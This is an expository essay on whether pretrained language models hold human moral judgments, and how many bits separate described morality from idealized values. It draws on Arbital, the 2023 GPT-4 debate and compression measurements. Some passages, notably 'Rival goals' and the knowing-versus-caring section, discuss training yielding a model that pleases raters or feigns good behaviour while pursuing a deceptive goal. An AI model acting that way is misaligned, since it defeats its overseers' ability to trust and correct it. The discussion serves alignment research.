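# Described Morality and Idealized Human Values in Pretrained Language Models

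## Two meanings of "human values" and the dispute over their complexity

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they run the program over a very large collection of books, web pages and other writing, and adjust its parameters (internal numbers, many billions in a large model) so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which only continues text. After a question, it may produce an answer, more questions or the rest of a forum page. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and shows a chosen character. One common method is to have people rate the model's answers, then adjust the parameters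 to make the kind of answer they rate highly more likely. The chatbots that the public uses are post-trained models.

Human writing is full of moral judgments, which together make up described morality. Language models learn about these judgments in pretraining, though nobody sets out to teach them, because they help predict text. For example, a story in which a man reads his sister's diary tends to continue differently from one in which he returns a lost wallet, and a model that misses the difference will predict the next words badly. Pretraining therefore leaves a good deal of information in the parameters about what people praise, excuse and condemn. Some of these judgments contradict each other, and some cultures have more weight than others because they have written more of the text.

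Many accounts of what an AI should value are based instead on idealized values, meaning what people would judge or want if their knowledge, reasoning or consistency were improved in some specified way. Suppose a woman with dementia asks her grandson where her husband is, and the husband died four years ago. Some people who write about such cases hold that she is owed the truth like anyone else, and others recommend telling her that he is out. Described morality contains both answers, in some proportion. Now suppose that a person who insists on the truth learns that she forgets the news within the hour and grieves anew each time she hears it, and then remembers telling comforting lies to a frightened child without regret. This person may come to accept the kind lie, or further thought may bring out a reason for honesty that nobody had put into words. Either way, what the person would conclude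 is a different fact from what they have written, and it depends on which facts they learn and how long they think.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

People suspected that human values are hard to write down before language models existed. The standard statement of this idea is *Complexity of value*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. The thesis is that if programmers had to finish an AI's goals in advance, with no later chance for the system to look at humans or take their advice, those goals would have to contain a large amount of information. Any AI whose goals fit into a short description would, on this view, do things that people find unacceptable. The amount of information is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question.

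Arbital distinguishes the complexity thesis from the older orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal, including a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Orthogonality alone would not make good AI difficult to build. If goodness were about as easy to encode as "make diamonds", a careful programmer could simply encode it. If the complexity thesis is true, goodness is not that easy to encode.

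Arbital's argument starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake: life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, among others. People often try to shorten such lists by explaining one item as a means to another. Freedom, for example, makes people happy, so perhaps only happiness counts. Arbital answers that this explanation works only for an agent too weak to have a better way of producing happiness. Such an agent might well add some freedom in order to add some happiness. A very powerful agent would look for whatever produces happiness most efficiently, and would end up with a great number of brains set to maximum pleasure and no freedom anywhere.

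The argument for the thesis then relies on three propositions, one of which is that value consists of many independent facts. In an example from Arbital, a programmer explains "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then, after another correction, a human living in a simulation. The programmer now has to explain that relationships should be real, which raises the question of what makes a relationship good. None of the earlier answers settles the next question, so each answer adds information.

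The next proposition is that these facts can't be reduced to a simple principle of the kind Jeremy Bentham hoped to base on pleasure. The argument rests on counting. There are 2^8000 different strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 2^7920 descriptions of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one string in 2^80 can have so short a description. (Arbital gives the far more cautious figure of fewer than one in 1,024.) The mathematics is sound, but it applies to strings picked at random, whereas evolution and culture produced human values, and such processes often leave patterns. Arbital concedes that no central proof covers every proposed simplification, but the counting argument gives a reason to expect a proposal to fail before examining it.

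The last proposition, fragility, is that small errors in the description cause large losses. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the possible value instead of 95% of it. If the missing bytes specified that somebody must be conscious to enjoy the good life, the AI could build a world with every outward feature of a good life but no conscious beings to enjoy it. Fragility is a separate claim from complexity, because small errors in a long description could matter little, while one in a short description could cause a large loss.

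Arbital also contrasts values with factual knowledge. Natural selection shaped human brains for questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes are poisonous, yet the same brains later worked out general relativity, because reasoning about facts has a simple core, roughly "prefer simpler hypotheses, and prefer those that fit the evidence". If values have no such core, an AI that does well on several kinds of moral problem may still fail on the next kind. The page advises suspicion towards an AI whose correct moral answers seem to come from nowhere, since it is more likely to have learned to say what wins its programmers' trust. The warning does not cover language models, whose answers come from an enormous amount of human writing.

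The thesis exempts "meta" solutions, and this exemption matters more for language models than all of this. Arbital's short version is that there is "no simple and non-meta solution" to the problem of AI preferences. When a reader asked beneath the page what "meta" meant, the phrase's writer listed some examples: an AI that asks about ambiguities while it learns values from labelled examples, an AI that models what people mean and does that, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions of thought. Each describes a way of finding values instead of listing them, and a way of finding something can be much shorter than the thing found. The short phrase "the winning numbers in tomorrow's lottery" picks out exactly six numbers, although nobody can write them down yet.

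So even if the thesis is entirely correct, it rules out a short list of human values but not a short, adequate description of them. Arbital adds that nobody yet knows a simple rule for inferring humans' true values from observations of them, but this doesn't show that no such rule exists. Some short descriptions would also be useless in practice. A tiny program might in principle re-run evolution until something like humanity appeared, then read human values off the result. Arbital disqualifies this program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species in the process.

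It is less clear which values the thesis is about. According to Arbital, nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling what moral claims refer to. Its example of a possible answer is reflective equilibrium, the state people reach when they have adjusted their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. This suggests that the thesis is about idealized values. But Frankena's list, the main source of the thesis's intuitive appeal, consists of things people already say they value. The difference had little practical importance for most of the thesis's history, because no machine could produce either kind of values.

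### The argument over GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, changed that. A user could describe a situation in ordinary words and get back a sensible opinion on what to do. Several people concluded that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been wrong. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had done the most to spread the idea of complex value, which he illustrated with a story about a wish. A man asks a machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and the machine hurls her out, because he specified only her distance from the building and left out everything else he cared about. GPT-4 did not need to be told that the mother should survive. MIRI usually answered that this objection missed the point, because a clever AI would understand what people want and the difficulty was to make it care.

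In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) tried to move the debate past this exchange. He agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values. His argument concerned a third thing, which MIRI's writers had called value identification. This means producing an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie about what it understands or stay silent. GPT-4 does answer, and in Barnett's judgment its answers separated good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person could, at least for outcomes described in text. He expected later models to close the remaining gap. MIRI's writers had called this part of the problem hard, largely because value is complex. Barnett argued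 that since it was turning out to be easier than they had thought, they should become somewhat more hopeful.

Barnett deliberately limited his claim. He did not argue that GPT-4 cares about people or that the rest of alignment is easy. He also did not think he had refuted the complexity thesis, which he took to show only that an AI must learn human values because nobody can code them by hand. His evidence was informal and came from what anyone could see by talking to the model. He anticipated the objection that "as good as an average person" is too low a standard. He rejected it because the man in Yudkowsky's story needed a machine with ordinary good sense, and an ordinary person would have known how to carry the mother out.

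Yudkowsky replied in the thread below the post that he had never thought it hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes humans would approve. He thought hidden complexity mattered because developers have no reliable way to put any chosen thing into an AI's preferences, and the more complicated the thing, the harder and more dangerous the attempt. He agreed that the AI's predictions must capture it too, but compared progress on this to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine, if it were possible, might use the bearings, but improving them is no reason to expect one. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was disputing a claim the post did not make, since it had said explicitly that whether an AI would understand human values was not the issue.

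A third participant then described the disagreement in terms of message length. On one side, the complexity of value means that an AI will not come to care about the right things by chance, because they are a small target. On the other, a very short message can now point to roughly human values, using code that the commenter paraphrased as "and now call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett agreed that this was reasonably accurate, especially about his own position.

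An immediate reply to the summary was that "Dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment. Calling a moral philosopher would not solve any part of it either. Defenders of Barnett's side thought the comparison was unfair and tried twice in the thread to explain why. They argued that a person on the phone is slower and less intelligent than the AI asking the question, and knows little about the decision. A language model built into the AI would have none of these limitations, so consulting it would be more like consulting a person who shares the AI's whole train of thought.

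That answers the complaint that the call is useless, but the telephone example still shows that a short instruction can point to something complex. Both instructions are short because the information is already in the stranger's head or the model's parameters, and the instruction only has to indicate where to find it. Barnett's point still holds, because a developer who already has the model needs only a short instruction. But it is now a point about how much remains to be specified once the model exists, not about how complex values are in themselves. One commenter did try to put a limit on that complexity, arguing that if human values come from the genome, as Yudkowsky's own essays suggest, they cannot be more complicated than the genome, and that GPT-4 is roughly a thousand times larger. At best, this limit applies to the values people are born with, since the genome does not contain moral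 teachings that people learn, such as the Sermon on the Mount.

According to another comment in the thread, what matters is a goal's complexity relative to everything the model already represents about the world. A better model lowers this complexity for every goal, so human welfare becomes easier to point to, but so do human applause and correct prediction. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, a shorter pointer to human values helps only if the pointers to rival goals have not shrunk as much. The commenter took the success of language models to suggest that plain prediction is much easier to point to than human values. The commenter's key question was whether prediction is also easier to point to than a deceptive goal, meaning a long-term aim that a system pursues by playing along during training. The commenter thought the answer could go either way.

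### Knowing, caring and being in charge

The dispute repeatedly returned to the distinction between knowing values and caring about them. One defender of MIRI's position explained it by saying that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about chemistry too, so training for general competence corrects both. Such training does not correct a lack of concern for people, because a system can lack that concern and still be good at chemistry. An opponent replied that developers can choose what training penalizes: if half of the training examples penalize bad conduct, the system is penalized as much for bad conduct as for factual errors. The response was that training can reward only what can be observed, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well because it has worked out that good behaviour is rewarded. Barnett,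 in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, granted that such a system is conceivable and that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it.

That argument concerns whether an AI would act on a specification of human values. It doesn't settle whether the specification is a good one, because an AI could be fully committed to following a wrong specification.

A further reply did bear on the specification. The commenter argued that a language model's answers about ethics come from a predictive model of how humans talk about morality, and that no sane plan would let such a model govern what a superintelligence does with the galaxy. The commenter preferred ideas such as low impact or willingness to accept correction, but thought they were missing from the training data because people do not live by them. That last claim seems too strong, since, as another commenter pointed out, people write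 about these ideas even if they do not live by them, and "keep doing what these people say" is not an obscure thought. The main objection does not depend on it, though. Moral talk includes flattery, slogans, and things said to please a crowd, so even an exact prediction of what people say could differ from what they value.

In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional dialogue about the same dispute, one character takes the hopeful view and calls the behaviour of these systems "a statistical mirror of human common sense". That is a great relief to someone afraid of a machine that throws mothers out of buildings, but a system that mirrors people also reproduces their mistakes.

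GPT-4's answers also reflect its post-training, however, as Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his newsletter *AI #33*. He granted that GPT-4's common sense had to be some evidence for optimism, since everyone would have drawn gloomy conclusions from its absence. But he argued that human feedback had shaped the model to give the responses most likely to please the kind of people who rated it, and those responses need only look like common sense. Good answers from GPT-4 therefore do not show that a base model would give them as readily. But a few rounds of ratings carry much less information than the pretraining text, and it is hard to see how raters could have conveyed the whole of common-sense morality through them. Most of the content was presumably there before post-training, which brought it out and slanted it, but Barnett's evidence cannot separate the two contributions.

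### Definition 1 and Definition 2

A commenter who had read through the discussion concluded that the two camps meant different things by "human values". The commenter attributed "Definition 1" to Barnett and most of the others, on which human values are what one learns by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. The commenter attributed "Definition 2" to MIRI, on which human values are the outcome of an idealized process of deliberation, something like coherent extrapolated volition. Definition 1 is close to described morality, and Definition 2 is a version of idealized values.

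The commenter argued that GPT-4 can supply the values of Definition 1, as can a random passer-by. Finding those of Definition 2 would require new concepts and considerations, which seemed to the commenter about as difficult as original work in science or engineering, and so far beyond GPT-4. The commenter cited a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that people have not yet imagined most of the borderline cases the future holds, and would need full moral arguments to decide them. No set of labelled examples can contain the answers, because nobody has them yet. The commenter also mentioned in passing some doubt that Definition 2 defines anything coherent.

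The comparison with scientific work was a judgment about one model in 2023. It implies that working out idealized values depends partly on ability, and models have become much more capable since then. But a more capable model still needs to be told which deliberation to carry out, whose deliberation it is, and when to stop.

Nate Soares of MIRI defended something like Definition 2 with a different argument. He wrote that the hard part is identifying what would still be worth having after a very powerful system had pursued it with all its strength. Sensible answers to ethical dilemmas, such as calling an ambulance when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, do not determine that, and he thought they were never the hard part. He did not think ordinary people could identify it directly either. His best guess at the solution was indirection, so he too expected the instruction to be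 "meta". But he distrusted indirection through a language model. If the AI relies on what the model's imitation of a human would conclude after long reflection, small flaws in the imitation's philosophical reasoning will compound, and the conclusions may end up far from those of any careful human.

Barnett accepted the distinction but denied that it hurt his case. He agreed that an AI that runs the world on its own authority would need a description of human values at the level of coherent extrapolated volition, but Yudkowsky himself had advised against building such an AI first. Yudkowsky recommended a system for limited tasks instead. That system would have to know what people mean when they ask it to "cure cancer", including that the patients should live, but it would not need a complete theory of the good. An ordinary person's judgment might be enough for that purpose, and Barnett thought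 GPT-4 was real progress towards it because it generally does what users mean and points out ambiguities.

He seems to be right about limited tasks. Someone who asks for a cure has a fairly definite idea of what would count as a disaster, and described morality contains that idea. His answer becomes weaker as tasks get broader, and there is no sharp line between limited tasks and broad ones. Deciding which patients to treat first is still a task, and so is advising a government on how much to spend for people not yet born. On such questions, what people say now differs from person to person and may differ from what they would say after more thought.

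Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, came closest in the discussion to giving an estimate. He would bet that it takes far fewer bits to make a superintelligence behave like a trustworthy human than to make it carry out coherent extrapolated volition, and fewer still to make it accept correction, although all three numbers are large. He gave no derivation and did not say how much of the information a language model might already hold. That second omission matters because a developer can add about a dozen words to the short message, changing "ask it what's good" to "ask it what people would think good if they knew more and had thought longer".

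A dozen words may not be enough to specify idealized values. The commenter hairyfigment warned that "smarter", in an instruction like this, has no settled meaning for cases that have never existed, and that anyone who relies on the word is hoping that the model will interpret it as intended. If the model has learned the intended meaning, idealized values take hardly more words to specify than described ones. If it has not, somebody has to write down which facts people are to learn, which of their inconsistencies to remove and in whose favour, and whose conclusions count when they disagree, and the description may become very long. How much must a developer add to a pretrained model, beyond the short instruction that draws out described morality, to specify idealized values?

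## Defining and measuring the cost of a value target

Kolmogorov complexity provides a way to measure how much a developer must add. The complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the two languages and not on x, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

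To apply this to values, x has to be a definite object, such as a table of verdicts on a fixed list of questions or a program that returns a verdict on any question. Let D be described morality in such a form. Since people disagree, D may have to record proportions, such as the share of people who would tell the woman with dementia that her husband is dead. Let I be idealized values in the same form.

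### Length with the model supplied

The conditional complexity K(x | M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can also read M, which here is a pretrained model. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) says the program receives this extra input "for free". A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits, and none of them count towards K(x | M). The program can run the model any number of times, and only its own instructions count towards its length.

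K(x | M) can't exceed K(x) by more than a small constant, since a program doesn't have to use the model. It can be far smaller, as Barnett argued about GPT-4. K(D) may be enormous while K(D | M) is roughly the length of "ask the model what's good". The gap between the two kinds of values is K(I | M) − K(D | M), measured with the same model.

An upper limit on this difference follows from the way idealized values come about. Let P be the idealization procedure, meaning the rule that turns people's present judgments into idealized ones, so that I is the result of applying P to D. Take the shortest program that outputs D with the model's help, and the shortest program that outputs P with the model's help. Now write a longer program that contains both, along with a few fixed instructions: run the one, run the other, apply the resulting procedure to the resulting judgments, and print what comes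 out. This program outputs I, so the shortest program for I can't be longer than it is. Therefore

K(I | M) ≤ K(D | M) + K(P | M) + c,

where c is the length of the fixed instructions and is the same for every D, P and M. (The definition requires each program to mark its own end, so joining them needs no separators.) Without a model, the same inequality reads K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, for a function f applied to an object x, and Finzi and colleagues call it the information non-increase property. If one moves K(D | M) to the other side, the gap is at most K(P | M) + c. In other words, idealized values cost at most as much extra as it takes to write down the procedure for someone who already has the model.

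The gap can be very small. The phrase "what people would think good if they knew more and had thought longer" has 69 characters, or 552 bits at eight bits a character. If the model reliably turns that phrase into the intended procedure, the gap is no more than about 552 bits plus the constant. If the model turns it into some other procedure, the phrase doesn't specify I, and P needs a longer description.

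The inequality works in only one direction. Idealized values might be simpler than described ones. If everyone, after enough thought, came to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter, idealized values would include none of the taboos, loyalties and rules of etiquette that D contains, and the gap could be negative. The argument for the complexity of value gives reasons to doubt that reflection would end there, but the mathematics doesn't rule it out.

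The inequality also assumes that D, P and the model together determine the result, which may be false when idealization requires new knowledge. For example, whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive depends partly on what the lobster feels. If no text settles this, even unlimited computation on D and M may not settle it. P must then contain the missing fact or include research in the outside world, whose findings become further input. Either way, the cost includes this information, which the phrase "if they knew more" refers to but does not supply.

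### What the bound leaves out

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Two programs of equal length count the same even if one finishes in a second and the other needs a billion years, so deterministic computation adds almost nothing to complexity, however useful it is. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, so by this measure the trained system contains very little information beyond them. Yet it plays at a superhuman level and fills a large file, and getting the same play from the rules alone takes a lot of computation.

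Idealized values might be related to described morality as AlphaZero's play is related to the rules of chess. People's present judgments, together with a page of instructions for reflecting on them, might determine the answer to every moral question, but working out those answers might take more thinking than anyone has ever done.

Leonid Levin proposed a complexity measure that charges for time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as

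Kt(x) = min (|p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉),

where the minimum is over all programs p, of length |p|, that output x within t steps. The conditional version, Kt(x | M), again supplies the model without charge. Under this measure, doubling the running time costs one bit, and a trillion steps cost 40. That is a gentle penalty. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) takes an estimate of 10¹²³ for the number of computational steps in the universe since the Big Bang, and the logarithm of that number is only about 400 bits. Levin's measure would thus charge less for a computation as long as the history of the universe than for the 69 characters above.

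A developer with limited compute needs something stricter, such as a fixed limit on the number of steps. With such a limit, the shortest usable program may be much longer than K(x | M), because it has to include results that there is no time to compute. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) describes computational depth, which is this difference in length. For example, AlphaZero's parameters store the outcome of millions of practice games, so the games don't have to be played again before each move.

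Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as the time a standard computer needs to generate it from a program at most b bits longer than the shortest one. The b-bit allowance keeps an object from counting as deep merely because its shortest program is slow. A random string is shallow because the fastest way to produce it is to copy it out. In an abstract reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Bennett describes the digits of π and the human body as deep. He also proved a slow-growth law, which says that no deterministic process can quickly make a deep object out of shallow ones.

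The law rules out getting idealized values from a pretrained model in a few seconds only if those values are much deeper than the model and described morality already are, and nobody has shown that they are. The model is not shallow, since its training took an enormous amount of computing and the text it learned from records centuries of moral argument.

So the gap could turn out in three ways:

- It is short and quick to compute. A sentence or a page added to the prompt specifies idealized values, and the model can work out the answers at an ordinary cost.
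- It is short but slow to compute. A page still specifies them, but following the page correctly takes far more reasoning than anyone can pay for, so developers have to settle for approximations.
- It is long. No short procedure picks out the intended values, and somebody has to supply a great deal of information that is in neither the model nor the instructions.

More computing power helps when a procedure is slow, but not when its description is long, because a long description requires more information from people or decisions they have not yet made.

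### A thousand moral questions

Suppose, for example, that a target is a list of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions. Someone who knows nothing about the answers needs one bit of information for each, or 1,000 bits in all.

A model that assigns probabilities to the answers can be used to compress the list. As Tan, Du and Feng (2026) explain in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, arithmetic coding stores an item to which the model gives probability p in −log₂ p bits, with negligible overhead. An answer with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with probability 0.9 takes 0.152 bits, and one with probability 0.1 takes 3.32 bits. If the target is described morality, and the model gives the target answer a probability of 0.9 on each of the 1,000 questions, the whole list takes about 152 bits.

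Suppose that idealization reverses 50 of the answers. The model still gives 0.9 to the described answer, so the idealized answer to each of those questions has a probability of 0.1. The cost is 950 × 0.152 + 50 × 3.32, or about 310 bits. The reversals roughly double the cost, though they affect only one question in twenty.

Subtracting these two figures gives 158 bits, but that does not establish the size of the gap, because each figure is the length of a particular description and shorter ones may exist. The model assigns the higher probability to the described answer on all 1,000 questions, so the one-sentence instruction "take the answer the model rates more probable" produces every described answer. Adding a list of the 50 exceptions produces the idealized answers. There are about 2²⁸² ways to choose 50 questions from 1,000, so the list takes about 282 bits. If the instruction is short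 enough, both new descriptions are shorter than the earlier ones, yet the difference between them has grown from 158 bits to about 282. Subtracting one upper bound from another therefore need not give an upper bound on the gap. The figure of 282 does bound the gap, up to the constant, because "reverse these 50" is itself a procedure P, and the length of such a procedure bounds the gap directly.

This assumes that the 50 exceptions have nothing in common. If they all concern animals, and people changed their minds because they learned that the animals feel pain, then a rule such as "reverse the verdict wherever it assumed that the animal feels nothing" can replace the list. For 1,000 questions the rule saves little, and written out as plain text it might be longer than the list. But with 100,000 questions and the same share of reversals, the list grows to more than 28,000 bits while the rule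 stays the same length. Over the range of situations an AI might meet, whether the changes follow a rule matters much more than how many there are.

The rule may also exist but be too hard for the model to compute. Pseudorandom generators are short programs whose output is believed to be indistinguishable from coin tosses to anyone who lacks the key and has realistic computing power. Finzi and colleagues use them to show that the same data can be random for one observer and orderly for another with more computing time. If the 50 reversals resulted from very long reasoning, a model that could not carry out that reasoning might be unable to predict them and need the full 3.32 bits to encode each one. A high bit count could therefore mean either that the gap takes a long description or that it has a short description that takes too much computation to use.

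### Prompts, examples and adapters

No program can compute K(x | M) for every x, but researchers can find a program that works and use its length as an upper bound. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics, translation and instruction-following in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They defined the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's parameters. They built programs from prompts, training examples and small sets of additional parameters, and measured their length in bits. They did not count standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

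The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the score of one of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Since a program that short can't contain much mathematics, most of what it takes to solve the problems must already have been in the model.

The "chosen score" must be picked carefully when the task is a set of values. In the example above, the described answers agree with the idealized ones on 950 of 1,000 questions. If 95% agreement counts as success, described morality passes as idealized values and the gap is zero. An average score therefore hides the 50 disagreements, which are the reason to want idealization and, if values are as fragile as suggested on Arbital, could be the cases that matter most. A useful test has to score these reversed questions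 separately.

The simplest practical measure is prompt length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that most of their shortest programs came from prompts. The closest result for values is in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read some of a person's ratings and wrote a brief description of the values behind them. Another, Gemma 2 9B, used the description to predict the same person's other answers. On the four largest datasets, one of which consists of moral judgments, the descriptions preserved more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Sorting raters into two groups, which takes one bit per person, preserved 60% of that information for ratings of toxic language and 51% for American opinion surveys, but worked less well for the moral judgments. An earlier paper, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024),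 compressed people's choices between pairs of answers into a short list of principles, from which a model tries to reconstruct the choices.

These descriptions are encouragingly short, but Sorensen and colleagues also trained the predicting model on other raters' answers, and the description lengths don't count that training. The length of a prompt that works is only an upper bound on the length needed, because a shorter prompt may also work. We can't infer any bound from a prompt that fails, because the information may still be in the model and require a different prompt, or some training, to bring it out.

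Another measure is the cumulative loss on labelled examples. Researchers show the model one question at a time, record how many bits are needed to encode the correct answer using the model's current prediction, and train the model on that answer before moving to the next question. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Alice sends Bob the compressed answers one by one, and both train their copies in the same way. At the end Bob has all the answers and an identical trained model, though Alice never sent any parameters. The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses.

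In the thousand-question example, suppose the model works out the rule about animals after ten of the exceptions and then gives every idealized answer a probability of 0.9. Those ten exceptions take 33 bits and the other 990 answers about 150, for a total of 184 bits instead of 310. Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits the trained model would need for the same number of fresh questions, here 152, and call the remainder the excess description length. The excess here is 32 bits, which is what the model has absorbed about the rule. If the exceptions were arbitrary, the model would have nothing general to absorb and the excess would be close to zero, but somebody would still have to specify them. The full total is therefore the relevant figure for the cost of a value target. If the model also conditions each answer on all the earlier ones, the total measures how well the answers fit together.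 Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this connection exact in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*.

The total depends on the training algorithm and the question order. A better algorithm might have learned the rule after three exceptions, so this measure also gives only an upper bound.

The remaining measure is the size of an adapter, a small set of new parameters that developers train while leaving the model unchanged. The most common type is LoRA, whose "rank" determines how many parameters it has. Tan and colleagues measured how much information an adapter can store by training LoRA adapters to memorize random sequences, which contain no pattern that a model could have already learned. On a small model, the adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. An adapter file that uses 16 bits for each parameter is thus about five to eight times as large as the amount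 of information it can store. An adapter trained for a real task may use much less than its capacity.

The amount of information needed to teach a pretrained model a skill depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter with 13 parameters, or 208 bits, and raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own solutions are correct. When they trained an adapter of the same size to imitate written solutions, the score reached only 83%, and matching the better result took updates 100 to 1,000 times as large. An estimate based only on imitation would therefore have greatly overstated the information this skill requires. Their explanation is that imitation makes the adapter absorb every detail of the solutions, relevant or not,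 while a reward carries little irrelevant information.

This result has weaknesses as a measurement. The 208 bits don't include the post-training the model had already gone through. In another evaluation in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% before this training, which would make the gain much smaller. The reward is also reliable and easy to compute because a program can check answers in mathematics, but no such check exists for idealized values.

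In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained adapters of ordinary size, then compressed them as far as they could while keeping 90% of the improvement. For the same mathematical training data, the smallest adequate adapter took 0.41 bits per parameter of the uncompressed adapter on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model. The ranking of three datasets by bits required also changed across seven models. These differences are expected under conditional complexity, because the number of bits needed depends on both the target and the model. The comparison between models is rough, because 90% of a large improvement is a different goal from 90% of a small one.

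The compression method also mattered. At about one bit per value, one method kept 86% of the improvement, while another kept only 3% even though it reproduced the adapter's numbers more accurately. David and colleagues therefore present their figures as achievable sizes and do not claim they are the smallest possible.

All of these measures have a more basic problem with idealized values, because they compare the model's answers with a list of correct ones and nobody has that list. Surveys can supply it for described morality, but asking people about idealized values gives D again. Researchers can write down a procedure, carry it out on some questions and use the results as labels. That measures the cost of the procedure's output, but it doesn't show that the procedure is the right one.

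Mathematics can't easily provide the missing lower bound either. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given proof system has a limit L, above which it can't prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. Finzi and colleagues note that on typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Researchers could demonstrate that a gap is short by writing down a short procedure and showing that it works. If the gap is very long, the evidence will have to be repeated failures to find a shorter procedure.

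### Rival goals

Even an exact value for K(I | M) would not tell a developer what training will produce, because rival goals that fit the training equally well may have shorter descriptions, as a commenter in the 2023 thread on Barnett's argument pointed out. In a simple model of training, each goal g consistent with the training data emerges with probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(g | M), so each additional bit halves its probability. If "do what people would endorse on reflection" takes 300 bits and "do what the raters will approve" takes 290, the goal of pleasing raters is about 1,000 times as likely to emerge. If a better M shortened these descriptions to 30 and 20 bits, they would still differ by 10 bits, and the odds would be the same.

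Described morality is also a rival of this kind. In the thousand-question example, it agrees with idealized values on 950 questions, so training on those can't favour idealized values over it. Training on the other 50 can, but only if somebody labels them with the idealized answers. Labels from ordinary raters would count against idealized values on all 50. A developer who relies on training must therefore know the idealized answers to some questions on which reflection would change people's minds, or have a trustworthy way of producing them.

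Real training does not follow the formula, and nobody knows how close it comes to preferring short descriptions. Speed probably matters too, because a language model can do only a limited amount of computing for each word it produces. If idealized values are short to describe but slow to compute, they would be at a disadvantage against any faster approximation that gives the same answers on the training questions. Described morality is such an approximation wherever it agrees with idealized values.

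## Testing how readily a pretrained model yields moral judgments

The gap compares two quantities, and the easier one to test is K(D | M), the information needed to specify described morality given the model, because people can supply the correct answers. Researchers choose a pretrained model and a set of moral cases that people have labelled, then compare the model's verdict on each case with the label. They repeat the test on a baseline that lacks the model's training, and they count the labels used to obtain the verdicts. If a few labels are enough to produce good verdicts, most of the information must already have been in the model.

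### The labelled cases

Many of these tests use ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes doing something, and the model must predict whether people would call it clearly wrong. In the well-being part, labelled "utilitarianism", the model is given two experiences, such as biting into a sour apple and biting into a pod of laundry detergent, and must predict which is more pleasant for the person having it.

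Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples in ETHICS. Other workers relabelled them, and Hendrycks and colleagues threw out the ones people disagreed on. The longer commonsense cases come from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The dataset includes only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. ETHICS also avoids divisive topics such as mercy killing. A high score therefore means that a model can predict moral judgments on which nearly all the people asked agree.

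### Getting an answer out of the model

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) read moral judgments from a model's next-word probabilities in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They give a model an unfinished sentence such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is", add up the probabilities of 14 approving words, and subtract those of 14 disapproving ones. This worked poorly at first because a small Llama model gave words of praise or blame only 2 to 16% of the probability when the sentence did not end in "morally". Adding two opening sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, raised this to between 31 and 63%. These sentences show the model what kind of word to produce but contain no moral judgments.

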